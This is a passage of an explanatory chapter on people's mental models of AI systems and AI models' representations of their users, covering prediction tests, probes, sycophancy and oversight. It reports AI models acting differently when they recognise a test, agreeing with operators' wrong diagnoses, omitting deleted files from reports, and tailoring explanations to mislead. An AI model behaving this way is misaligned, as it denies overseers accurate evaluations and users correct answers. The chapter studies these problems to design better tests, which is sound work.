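The prediction test works best here only because the researcher already suspected the mistake. A question about passwords will not reveal a belief that the agent remembers last week's instructions. Interviews and drawings can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to test, and a prediction test can then show how many people hold them. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues saw promise in having people predict an AI's decisions and then interviewing them.

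Questions can also influence the answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the prompts for participants who fall silent include "Did the AI's certainty score impact your decision in any way?" After hearing this question, someone who never looked at the score may feel that it should have mattered. Participants in the same study also rate how much the explanations helped them judge the system's reliability. A person can find an explanation extremely helpful and still misjudge the system, so this rating cannot replace a test of what they know.

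Questionnaires can combine several kinds of evidence. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing fairness, uses factual questions, predictions of what the system will do, and explanations in the participant's own words. The researchers knew of no shared guidelines for building such questionnaires, and found that existing questionnaires vary widely in their questions and scoring. A designer therefore cannot compare a score of 70% on one questionnaire with 70% on another.

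Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of people's models of AI systems. Some evaluated a particular system, while others looked for lay theories about a whole class of systems. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. The review offers nine guidelines to help researchers choose more deliberately. For a company deploying an agent, the difference in aims matters most, because a survey of what the public thinks about chatbots does not show what the company's operators believe about the agent they use every day.

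### What people cannot put into words

People who act by practised skill, like Rasmussen's power-station operators, may never have put what they know into words. When a researcher asks them afterwards, they may offer a sensible explanation that played no part in what they did. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, warned in *Verbal Reports as Evidence of the Process Operator's Knowledge* (1979) that people can give reports that do not match their observable behaviour, and that they are unable to report much of what they do.

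A programmer may gradually stop giving an AI agent long tasks in one old part of the code, without ever deciding to. The habit reflects a belief about where the agent fails, but the programmer may not mention that belief when asked about the agent's weaknesses. Records of behaviour can help reveal such beliefs. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that data on how people play a game with an AI can reveal their mental models of it, in addition to what they consciously say.

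Behaviour is also ambiguous. The programmer might be avoiding the old code because a colleague is responsible for it. So a record of which tasks people give an agent is most useful for choosing what to ask them about.

### A prediction test and what it measures

A prediction test avoids part of the problem with verbal reports because people can make a forecast without knowing their reasons for it. A team can run one as follows.

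1. Collect tasks from the work the AI will do, including unusual ones, and sort them into kinds before looking at any results.
2. Run the AI on every task and mark each result by a fixed standard. If it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, run it several times.
3. Show people each task without the AI's answer, and ask whether the AI will succeed. Keep the results from them until the end, or the test will teach them what it is trying to measure.
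4. Compare the share of tasks on which people expected success with the share on which the AI succeeded. The difference is their overall optimism or pessimism.
5. Compare how often people expected success on tasks where the AI succeeded and on tasks where it failed. The difference shows how well they know where it fails.
6. Ask people to explain some of their predictions, especially the wrong ones.

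An invented example shows why the test needs both comparisons. An AI decides whether insurance claims are valid. Two-thirds of the claims are routine, and it gets 95% of these right, but only 50% of the unusual ones. In a test with 100 routine claims and 50 unusual ones, it is therefore right on 95 routine claims and 25 unusual ones, which is 120 of 150, or 80%.

Maria has read that the system is 80% accurate, but doesn't know which claims it gets wrong. Tom expects it to get every routine claim right and every unusual one wrong.

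| | Expects success, all 150 claims | On the 120 the AI gets right | On the 30 it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 120 (80%) | 96 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Tom | 100 (67%) | 95 (79%) | 5 (17%) |

Maria's estimate of the AI's overall success rate is exactly right, but she expects success just as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Tom underestimates the success rate by 13 percentage points, but he can tell most of the failures from the successes.

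Tom and Maria now use the AI to decide claims. Alone, each of them gets 70% right on both routine and unusual claims. Anyone who always accepts the AI's answer gets 80%. Tom accepts it on routine claims and decides the unusual ones himself. The AI gets 95 right and he gets 35 right, for a total of 130, or about 87%. Maria decides the 30 claims on which she expects the AI to fail and accepts its answer on the rest. The AI gets 96 right and she gets 21 right, for a total of 117, or 78%, which is less than she would have got by always accepting the AI's answer.

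Overriding the AI on an unusual claim raises the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 70%, but on a routine claim it lowers the chance from 95% to 70%. Routine claims are twice as common, so overriding improves overall accuracy only if operators override unusual claims at more than 2.5 times the rate they override routine ones. Telling operators the system's average accuracy does not help them do this.

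The calculation also depends on Tom's own ability. If he got only 45% of the unusual claims right on his own, he would do better to accept the AI's answers on those too, even though he knows the AI is weak at them. The test should therefore measure how well people do the task alone. It also needs enough tasks of each kind, because an AI that is right half the time could easily get three or seven right out of ten.

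### Separating ability from difficulty

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, used predictions to estimate what abilities people attribute to an AI. They adapted item response theory, which examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The expected score depends on the difference between the two:

score = f(ability − difficulty)

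In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, or about 9 correct answers out of 12. Kelly and colleagues applied the method both to real scores and to the scores that people expected the AI to get. The expected scores showed how each participant perceived the AI's ability and the difficulty of each set of questions.

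The researchers recruited 203 online workers, who each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as people on each topic. Two-thirds of participants saw the actual scores after making their estimates, and the rest never did.

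Without feedback, participants expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than themselves on average, and another person only 0.8 points higher. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates mainly during the first four to six sets. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Participants could earn a bonus for estimating the AI's or other person's scores well, so a lack of incentive does not explain the bias.

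To test whether participants thought of the AI as generally good or bad, or as better at some topics than others, the researchers compared a version of the model with one perceived ability to a version with four. The four-ability version did better on estimates they had held back. It gave the score that a participant actually named a probability of about 18% (geometric mean), compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for a random guess between 0 and 12. Participants therefore noticed some strengths and weaknesses, but they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than another person's, although the real scores showed similar patterns for both.

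With the less accurate AIs, this expectation led participants to lower their estimates on all four topics after the first round, even though they had started by underestimating the AI at mathematics and video games. They made Maria's mistake of treating a disappointing overall result as evidence about every kind of question.

Participants also misjudged their own performance. Those paired with the less accurate AIs or people came to predict that they would score about the same as their partners, although they actually scored about three points higher. In the insurance example, someone with this belief would accept too many of the AI's answers even after learning where it fails.

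The size of these biases may not carry over to current systems. The language models date from 2023 or earlier, the task was trivia, and the participants were not necessarily experts in the topics or in AI. The method still applies to current systems, because it requires only predicted and actual scores on several kinds of task.

### How a system works and where it fails

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied whether a better mental model leads to better results. They had 62 people use a music recommender over five days. Some received a short lesson on how it chose songs, while others learned only how to operate it. The lesson helped people form sounder models. Participants whose models improved most during the study were also more likely to get the recommender to work to their satisfaction. The second result is a correlation, so keener participants may have both learned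 more and put more effort into adjusting the recommender.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied whether people can learn in which cases an AI system fails, leaving aside how it works. They called the division between its successes and failures the error boundary. Participants played a game in which an AI named Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept its judgement, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button for the correct answer, which earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so participants could not rely on their own expertise.

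One participant's choices show how this learning happens. Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money by accepting it on small blue ones. Eventually she started rejecting its advice on the blue ones, but accepted it on a red one and lost again. She worked out that the colour made no difference only after that loss.

Participants scored higher when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described all the failures than when it took two combinations. They generally did worse as the number of visible features grew. Randomness also made the task harder. When Marvin sometimes succeeded inside its area of weakness but never failed outside it, more people chose correctly as the game went on. When it also failed 15% of the time outside that area, people hardly improved, and only about half chose correctly.

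This last result may understate what people had learned. With Marvin right 85% of the time, accepting its judgement earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a cautious person who had found the pattern might still have pressed the button. Other results may look too good, because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of participants as probable spam.

Marvin's mistakes had no mechanism that participants could understand. In Rasmussen's terms, participants learned a rule, with "small circle" as the sign for rejecting Marvin's advice. Such a rule doesn't help them with an object that has a new feature. People can therefore pass a prediction test using only rules if all the tasks are familiar. To find out whether operators can reason about an AI system, a team should test them on tasks unlike any they have seen the system attempt.

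### Beliefs about language models and agents

Nobody can test a language model on everything it might do, so people generalise from the few things they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging how it would do on other questions. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models did not always match their expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

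One explanation is that people reason about a model as they would about a person. Someone who can solve a difficult physics problem can usually add up a bill, so people reasonably expect the same of a model that solves one. As the model does better on difficult questions, people will think to check fewer of its easy answers.

The way an answer is written can also raise people's confidence in it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' confidence, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and could better tell right answers from wrong ones.

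A prediction test that hides the AI's answers will miss this effect. The team can add a second round in which people see each answer before judging whether it is correct. If someone predicts well in the first round but accepts nearly every answer in the second, the problem is how the AI presents its answers, and teaching that person more about its weaknesses may help little.

Research on agents relies more on interviews. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers at Microsoft who worked with tools that combine several AI agents. The developers thought of these systems as teams of specialists, such as assistants and reviewers. They also described errors spreading from one agent to another, and agents getting stuck in loops.

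The comparison with a team leads to testable predictions. In a human team, a reviewer who did not write a report may notice errors that the writer missed. If the writing agent and the reviewing agent use the same language model, they may miss the same errors. The interviews show how these developers think about their tools, but not whether the tools behave as they expect. They also provide little evidence about people outside the company. Naik and colleagues contacted 18 people from online communities of AI developers, and only one replied.

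Existing beliefs can also be hard to change. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) gave 48 people one of two descriptions of an AI writing assistant to study how the resulting mental models affected their use of it and the letters they wrote. The study recruited people who knew little about such tools because experienced users often bring models of their own. A company that corrects a misconception in its training material should therefore test its experienced operators again to check whether the new description has replaced the old belief.

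### What happens to the model after an update

In the trivia study, people's estimates began to settle after they had seen the results of about 50 to 70 questions. An operator whose supplier updates the AI every few weeks may have to start again before their estimates settle. Hoefer (2025) argues that adding AI to software also creates new difficulties for people forming a mental model of it, and presents a calendar with AI features as a case study.

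An update can make an AI more accurate but lower the accuracy of the operator who uses it. Suppose a new version of the insurance AI gets 126 of the 150 claims right, up from 120. It gets 46 of the 50 unusual claims right, but only 80 of the 100 routine ones. Tom still accepts its answers on routine claims and decides the unusual ones himself. He gets 80 + 35 = 115 right, or 77%, down from 87%. In earlier research, Bansal and colleagues found that more accurate updates can harm joint performance in this way. They recommended checking what share of the old version's correct answers the new version also gets right. Here the share is at most 105 out of 120, or 87.5%, so this check would have revealed the problem to the supplier.

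*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* cites a study by Gero and colleagues in which players of a word-guessing game tended to revise their mental models after anomalies. But Tom won't see any anomalies, because he no longer checks the routine claims. After each update, the team should rerun the test tasks and tell operators which kinds of task have got worse, as well as the new average.

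Operators can still form a stable mental model of the things that updates don't change. If ordinary software controls which folders an agent can open, an operator can learn those limits once and rely on them until someone changes that software. But the operator should expect a list of the agent's strengths to go out of date.

### One term for several things

Rasmussen treated a mental model as a representation of a system's constraints. Bansal and colleagues used the term for a person's sense of which cases an AI will get right, and Kelly and colleagues described it in terms of perceived ability and difficulty. Naik and colleagues included metaphors, such as the team. Sanchez, Yun and their co-organisers note that researchers also use the term interchangeably with "folk theories" and "sensemaking".

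Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, use "mental models" to mean ideas that a description can activate. In four experiments with 2,702 people in total, they described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased people's moral concern for AI more than describing it as autonomous did, but autonomy had more effect on how threatening AI seemed. These reactions may influence support for regulation, but they don't show whether people could predict what a particular AI would do.

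The different meanings are related. Someone who thinks of agents as a team may expect the reviewer to be reliable, and so accept whatever it has approved. But a person can have one kind of model without another. Tom, for example, knows where the insurance AI fails but may not know why. A designer reading a study of mental models should therefore look at what the participants had to do before applying its results to operators.

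Most of these tests measure less than Rasmussen's definition requires. A prediction test does not show whether people can find the cause of a problem or choose a change that would fix it. To test this, a team can show operators a failed task, ask what went wrong and what they would change, and then run the AI again with that change. If the AI rejected a valid claim because it never received the repair invoice, an operator with a good mental model will ask for the invoice to be included, while one who knows only that unusual claims are risky will have to decide the claim by hand.

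## Finding out how an AI system represents its operator

While an operator learns where an AI system fails, the system uses a representation of the operator. A language model that explains a fault differently to an engineer and a student has inferred some difference between them, correctly or not. To check the representation, an analyst has to decide what kind of description of a person to look for.

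In 1983 Rasmussen redrew his abstraction hierarchy to describe a person instead of a plant. The middle column of the table gives his descriptions. The last column gives invented examples of what a machine might represent at each level. Rasmussen did not use the hierarchy this way.

| Level | Description of a person | What a machine might represent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Values, myths, religions, intentions | The operator wants full power back before the evening peak |
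| Abstract function | Information processing | The operator has seen the alarm but not the flow reading |
| Generalised function | Psychological mechanisms | The operator tends to stick to a first diagnosis |
| Physical function | Physiology | The operator has been awake for 18 hours |
| Physical form | Anatomy | The operator can reach the emergency valve |

Every level is useful to some profession, but Rasmussen held that in ordinary working life people predict one another from the top down, using intentions, motives, accepted practice and a common-sense idea of what people can do. He wrote that bottom-up explanations play "literally no role" because the human organism is too complex and flexible. That is too strong, since anyone who has worked nights makes allowances for a tired colleague. His practical advice holds up better. Someone planning for an unfamiliar event should know what people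 in that workplace value and which myths they believe, such as that the alarm on line 2 is always false.

In *Cognitive systems engineering*, a paper from the same year that a journal reprinted in 1999, Hollnagel and Woods observed that operators use a model of the machine and that the machine similarly "has an image of the operator". They argued that designers should match this image to how people think as well as to their bodies. For example, a control panel may have buttons of the right size for a finger but light a hundred alarms in a minute, more than an operator can read.

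### Models that designers build in

Some designers write the image as mathematics. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders treated a person watching several instruments as a device that samples signals. To follow a reading, a person has to look at it at least twice during its fastest swing. The operator therefore has to look every 10 seconds at a gauge that completes a swing in 20 seconds, and every 2 seconds at one that takes 4. If each look takes half a second, the slow gauge occupies 5% of the operator's time and the fast one 25%. Three more fast gauges would bring the total to 105%, so the designer knows before building the panel that nobody could keep up with it.

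Later models from control theory added a reaction delay and random error in what the person sees, with more error for instruments that get less attention. They assumed that the person controls the machine as well as those limits allow. These models suit practised tasks because a well-trained person has adapted to the task. In Rasmussen's view, they therefore mainly describe the environment, "as seen through the man", and contain little about what the person would do in a new situation.

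### Explaining only the difference

A planner, software that works out a sequence of actions, can keep an explicit estimate of what its operator believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues used such an estimate to choose explanations in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). The planner compares its own model with its estimate of the person's, then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make its plan the best one there too.

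Suppose a warehouse robot has to take a parcel to the dock. The route through the loading bay is 40 metres long, the corridor route 70 metres and the route across the yard 90 metres. The operator sees the robot set off across the yard. The robot's planner has four facts that it assumes the operator lacks:

- the loading bay door is locked;
- cleaners have closed the corridor;
- the robot's battery is at 60%, not 80%;
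- another parcel has just arrived at the dock.

The operator would expect the robot to take the loading bay if it explains nothing or mentions only the corridor, and to take the corridor if it mentions only the locked door. If it mentions both, the operator would see the yard as the shortest open route, so the planner includes those two facts and leaves out the battery and the other parcel.

The method depends on the planner's estimate of what the operator believes. If the operator also believes that the yard is flooded, the two facts make the robot's choice look worse. The method also assumes that the operator can work out the best plan from the corrected facts. This is easy with three routes, but an operator who has all the planner's information about a hundred deliveries may still be unable to see why it chose one sequence over another.

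Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, placed such systems in a wider framework. It separates the task as it really is from six models that the operator and the AI system hold. The examples here come from the warehouse:

| Holder | Model of the whole task | Model of itself | Model of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The parcel must reach the dock by noon | "I can unlock the loading bay" | The robot takes the shortest open route |
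| AI system | The parcel must reach the dock today | The robot can cross the yard on its present charge | The operator doesn't know about the locked door |

The framework shows where a misunderstanding lies. Here the operator and the robot disagree about the deadline, so explaining the route won't fix it. The framework also shows that, instead of explaining its plan, the robot can choose one that fits the operator's model of the robot, such as a familiar route over a quicker one that would look strange.

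Zahedi and colleagues used this framework to review earlier systems, including some that try to correct what people believe about their own part in a task. Those systems were all designed on the assumption that the machine's estimate of the person was right, which bears directly on the last cell of the table. The review also found no work on people who adapt to the machine's model of them, although chatbot users do this whenever they begin a question with "I'm a nurse".

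### Reading a language model's picture of its user

Training can lead a language model to form an estimate of its operator that nobody programmed into it. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, found that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about essay writers from their text alone. But the inferences a model makes on request might not affect its ordinary answers, so researchers also use a probe to look inside the network.

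A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the network's internal activity. To build one for expertise, a researcher collects conversations with people known to be novices or experts, runs them through the model, and saves the vector of activity at one layer. The researcher then fits a set of weights, one for each number in the vector:

score = (weights × activity) + constant

chance that the user is an expert = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>)

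In an invented example with a vector of only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.6, −0.4, 1) and a constant of −1, the score is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1, which gives a 75% chance that the user is an expert. The researcher tests the probe on conversations that were not used to fit the weights.

A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about expertise. As in the spider experiment, the researcher has to change the activity to find out whether the model uses that information. Subtracting twice the weights from the vector lowers the score to about −1.9, which corresponds to an 87% probability that the user is a novice. The arithmetic guarantees this change, so the researcher has to look for evidence in what the model then writes. If it starts defining technical terms that it previously left undefined, the direction in the network affects how the model responds to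 the user.

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues put both steps into a working product, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They built probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model. A panel beside the chat window showed the readings during the conversation, and users could change them and see how the answers changed. People who tried it liked seeing the model's internal state, which helped them expose biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control.

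The probes that fed the panel were between 94% and 98% accurate. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this accuracy the wording of the conversations could explain. A classifier that used only short sequences of characters and words, with no access to the language model, was between 92% and 98% accurate. The accuracy of every published reading probe fell within the classifier's margin of error, so high accuracy alone may not be strong evidence that the model represents its users.

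Garg compares a probe with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share of the available gain = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

By this measure, if the ceiling is 100%, a probe that scores 96% when words alone give 95% has gained one of the five available points, or 20%. One that scores 75% when words alone give 50% has gained half, so its lower score is better evidence. Other published probes pass this test easily. Some probes for whether a statement is true were 96–99% accurate on kinds of statements they had not been trained on, where a classifier using only the wording did no better than chance.

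It is hard to draw conclusions from Chen's conversations because language models role-played the users and wrote lines meant to reveal each attribute. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. Garg's calculation does not apply to the experiments that changed the answers, which are separate evidence. The difference between detecting a user's words and representing the user matters to a designer when the words are misleading. For example, a teacher who asks about "my homework sheet" uses a student's words, and a probe that has learned the words will classify the teacher as a student.

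### A flag that is usually wrong

Even a sound probe can mislead a designer who forgets how common each kind of user is. Suppose a company adds a probe for expertise to the AI system that its engineers consult. The probe is 85% accurate for novices and experts alike, and 10% of the users are novices. Among 1,000 users:

| | Flagged as novice | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 85 | 15 | 100 |
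| Experts | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 220 flagged users, or about 39%, are novices. If the system hides the advanced settings from flagged users, it will hide them from 135 experts to protect 85 novices. A program that called everyone an expert would be right 90% of the time, making it more accurate than the probe, which is right 85% of the time. A laboratory test in which half the participants were novices would not have revealed the problem, because 85% of the flags would have been right.

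If the errors were independent, requiring two flags from separate conversations would raise the share of correct flags to 78%, with about 72 novices and 20 experts flagged. But an expert who writes in short, plain sentences will probably write that way in both conversations. Asking the flagged person would be more reliable, and if a flag only prompts the question "Would you like the steps explained?", an expert can answer in a few seconds.

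### Changing what the model assumes

A researcher can check properties of a user such as expertise, but what the model assumes about them may differ from the facts. An operator who wants to understand the model's answers needs to know what it assumes, even if the assumption is false. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore used the model's own guesses as the standard. They gave the model real conversations, asked multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, ranging from education to intent and trust in AI, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer.

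They then gave the same questions to a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. Their program compressed 4,096 numbers from the original model into a vector of 128 and added it to the copy's activity. They trained the compression until the copy's answers matched the original's as closely as possible. The vector was the copy's only source of information about the user, so researchers can read it to see the assumption about the user or alter it to change that assumption.

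The method worked on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. On Llama 3.1, altering the vector made the model give the intended answer about the user in 78% of trials, compared with 21% when the researchers altered the full activity directly and 13% when they made a random change of the same size. The method also affected ordinary answers. When the researchers changed the user's assumed income from middle to low, the model recommended cheaper travel. Changing the user's assumed intent changed whether a model refused the same harmful request.

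On Llama 3.1, attributes that the researchers had not meant to change flipped in 37% of trials, so a new answer does not show by itself which assumption produced it. The researchers also tried several strengths for each method and chose the best. The model's guesses may also be poor, since *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this same Llama model is poor at assigning demographic attributes to users when asked. If a model rates the options as almost equally likely, forcing it to choose one could make it look as if it holds a belief.

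Holmov and colleagues also tested an older kind of probe, trained on prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where probes trained on the model's own guesses scored about 0.7. Part of the gap between 0.4 and 0.7 arises because the model's guesses were also used as the correct answers. But the drop from 0.99 to 0.4 should concern anyone who plans to install a probe after testing it on scripted users.

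A probe can find only the attributes that someone chose in advance. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained a decoder to extract a model's assumptions about its user from the model's activity. The decoder did better than asking the model directly, and it predicted how the model would behave after researchers edited that activity. In one of their examples, an assistant infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. A dashboard limited to age, gender, education and income would have missed that inference.

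### Answers fitted to the person

A good adviser often adapts an answer to its reader, for example by defining "pressure" for a trainee who needs it but not for an engineer. This causes trouble when it removes something the operator needed and the operator can't tell. A system that wrongly assumes the operator is an expert may leave out the warning that a valve must be shut first. Holmov and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues which found that leading models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, and rarely mention it.

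A changed answer doesn't show that the system inferred anything about the operator. Someone who has been chatting about prams and then asks what salary to request may get a different figure, either because the model has assigned the user a gender or because the topic itself affects the number. If the topic is the cause, editing the assumed gender won't remove the effect. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* investigates the cause by asking one model to name the user's demographic group and by training probes on two other models, since a model's report does not always match its internal activity.

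When an AI agent remembers information about a person between sessions, its choices can reveal that information. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) presents an attack in which the attacker guesses what the agent has stored, gives it a task designed to test the guess, and revises the guess based on the agent's choices. For example, an agent that always books step-free hotels reveals something about its owner without disclosing any record. The attack works however the agent stores the information, so encrypting the record would not prevent it.

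Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' stated opinions, does more damage in fault diagnosis. If an operator asks what is wrong and mentions suspecting the drain valve, a sycophantic AI system gives the drain valve as its diagnosis. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) traced the tendency partly to training on human ratings, because people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. The tendency has persisted since then. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Later that year, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

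A team can measure how much a system defers to its operator by asking it about the same faults with and without a wrong suggestion from the operator. Suppose the system diagnoses 80 of 100 faults correctly when the operator offers no opinion, and 55 when the operator suggests a wrong cause. Some of that drop may be reasonable, because an operator standing beside the machine may know something that the system doesn't. To check whether the system is deferring to the operator's evidence or to the operator, the team can attribute the same suggestions to a colleague on another shift who saw the same things. If the system then gets 75 right, most of the drop came from the opinion being the operator's.

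### Noticing a test

The person using an AI system may be an examiner, and a system that can tell will behave differently for examiners than for operators. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, jointly reported that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested than when they were not. Training against covert actions had greatly reduced them, but the researchers could not rule out that better recognition of tests explained part of the reduction.

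Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. An agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks when it takes them for real work, and in 1% when it takes them for tests. If it recognises 60% of tests, examiners will see a rate of 4.6%:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

A later version of the agent recognises 90% of tests, and the measured violation rate falls to 1.9%. The examiners report that violations have fallen by more than half, but operators who give the agent real work see no change.

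In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra still reasoned in writing about their tests. A probe for test awareness that passes Garg's check could also catch cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Test prompts tend to resemble one another, and a classifier might recognise them by their wording even if the model had not. One way to address this is to mix recorded tasks from real work with the tests and check whether the agent behaves differently on them.

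### Theory of mind or shallow cues?

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. They often test it in children with a story about a false belief. In the story, Sam puts a toy in a box and leaves, and then someone moves it to a basket. The child says where Sam will look for the toy. The right answer is the box, because Sam believes the toy is still there.

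In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 tasks of this kind. Each task had eight stories, including some in which the person's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while models from a few years earlier solved none.

Tomer Ullman had already shown that an earlier model's success was fragile, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one familiar story, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and Sam sees only the label, so he believes the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it contained chocolate, as though it had matched the story to a known pattern without taking into account what Sam could see. Ullman argued that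 such failures should count for more than a high average score.

Rasmussen had made the same argument about models of people in 1983. He wrote that successful performance does not validate a model and that only tests of its limits and errors can. A machine that predicts its operator correctly all week may be relying on the operator's routine. Newer language models may well handle the transparent bag, but their success shows little if the published example was in their training data, so a tester has to keep inventing alterations.

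Answering questions about Sam is also different from keeping track of the person one is working with. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, found that models which could predict a partner's behaviour often failed to adapt their own to it, even when the partner followed a very simple pattern. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), however, reports that language models can generally discover unstated preferences through conversation and use them, though results varied widely between tasks. But another language model played the user in that study, and it may have given hints that a person would not.

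The useful question for an operator is whether a system tracks what the operator knows and believes, which is narrower than whether it has a theory of mind. For example, an operator may believe that each change to a file needs separate approval, when one approval covers the whole session. A team can give an agent a conversation in which the operator reveals this belief, and see whether the agent corrects it before making a second change. The team can then alter the conversation so that the operator has just read the rule. If the agent still gives the same correction, it is responding to the topic rather than to what the operator knows.

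### Letting the system teach its operator

If a language model can track what its operator knows, it might use this to help the operator understand the model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose this under the name "agentic interpretability" in *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Over a long conversation, the language model would build a mental model of the operator and use it to choose explanations, as a teacher does, so that the operator forms a better mental model of the system. A cooperative model could also point out concepts that no person has a word for and that researchers inspecting the network would not know to look for.

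The proposal extends model reconciliation from planners to language models. An engineer could check the warehouse planner's written list of facts and its written estimate of the operator, but a language model has neither. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach gives up completeness for interaction, and that it is less suited to high-stakes work with possibly deceptive models. They also expect it to be hard to evaluate, because the person's responses are part of the method. A good result may therefore reflect how quickly the person learns rather than how well the method works.

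A system with a more accurate model of its examiner can also mislead them more effectively. Such a system can calculate the fewest facts needed to make a good plan look best. If nothing requires its statements to be true or complete, it can use the same calculation to make a bad plan look best. Zahedi and colleagues describe planners that already do something similar, deliberately choosing actions that reveal their goal to friendly observers and conceal it from hostile ones. A language model could mislead people without intending to. If training rewarded explanations that people found satisfying, the model could learn which omissions a particular kind of person fails to notice.

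This is a reason to test the teaching rather than forbid it. The team can have operators predict, before and after the system's lessons, what the system will do on tasks it did not choose. The team can also ask the system to explain the same action twice, once with the operator presented as a specialist in the subject and once as a newcomer, and compare both explanations with the log of the agent's commands. The vocabulary should differ, but if only the specialist's version mentions that the agent deleted a file, the system has adapted which facts it reports to its audience, as well as the wording.

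## Arranging human oversight of AI agents

A team can test whether an agent fails to report files it has deleted, but when the agent deletes the wrong file in real work, someone has to notice and know what to do. That person may once have done the work by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation makes it harder for people to take over while removing the practice they need to do so.

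### What automation leaves to people

A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that this removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the hard ones. By the time the operator takes over, something is usually wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

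Operators lose skill when they don't use it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, but after a long period of only watching, the same operator may overshoot and make the process oscillate. Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who takes over also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an emergency leaves no time to do so.

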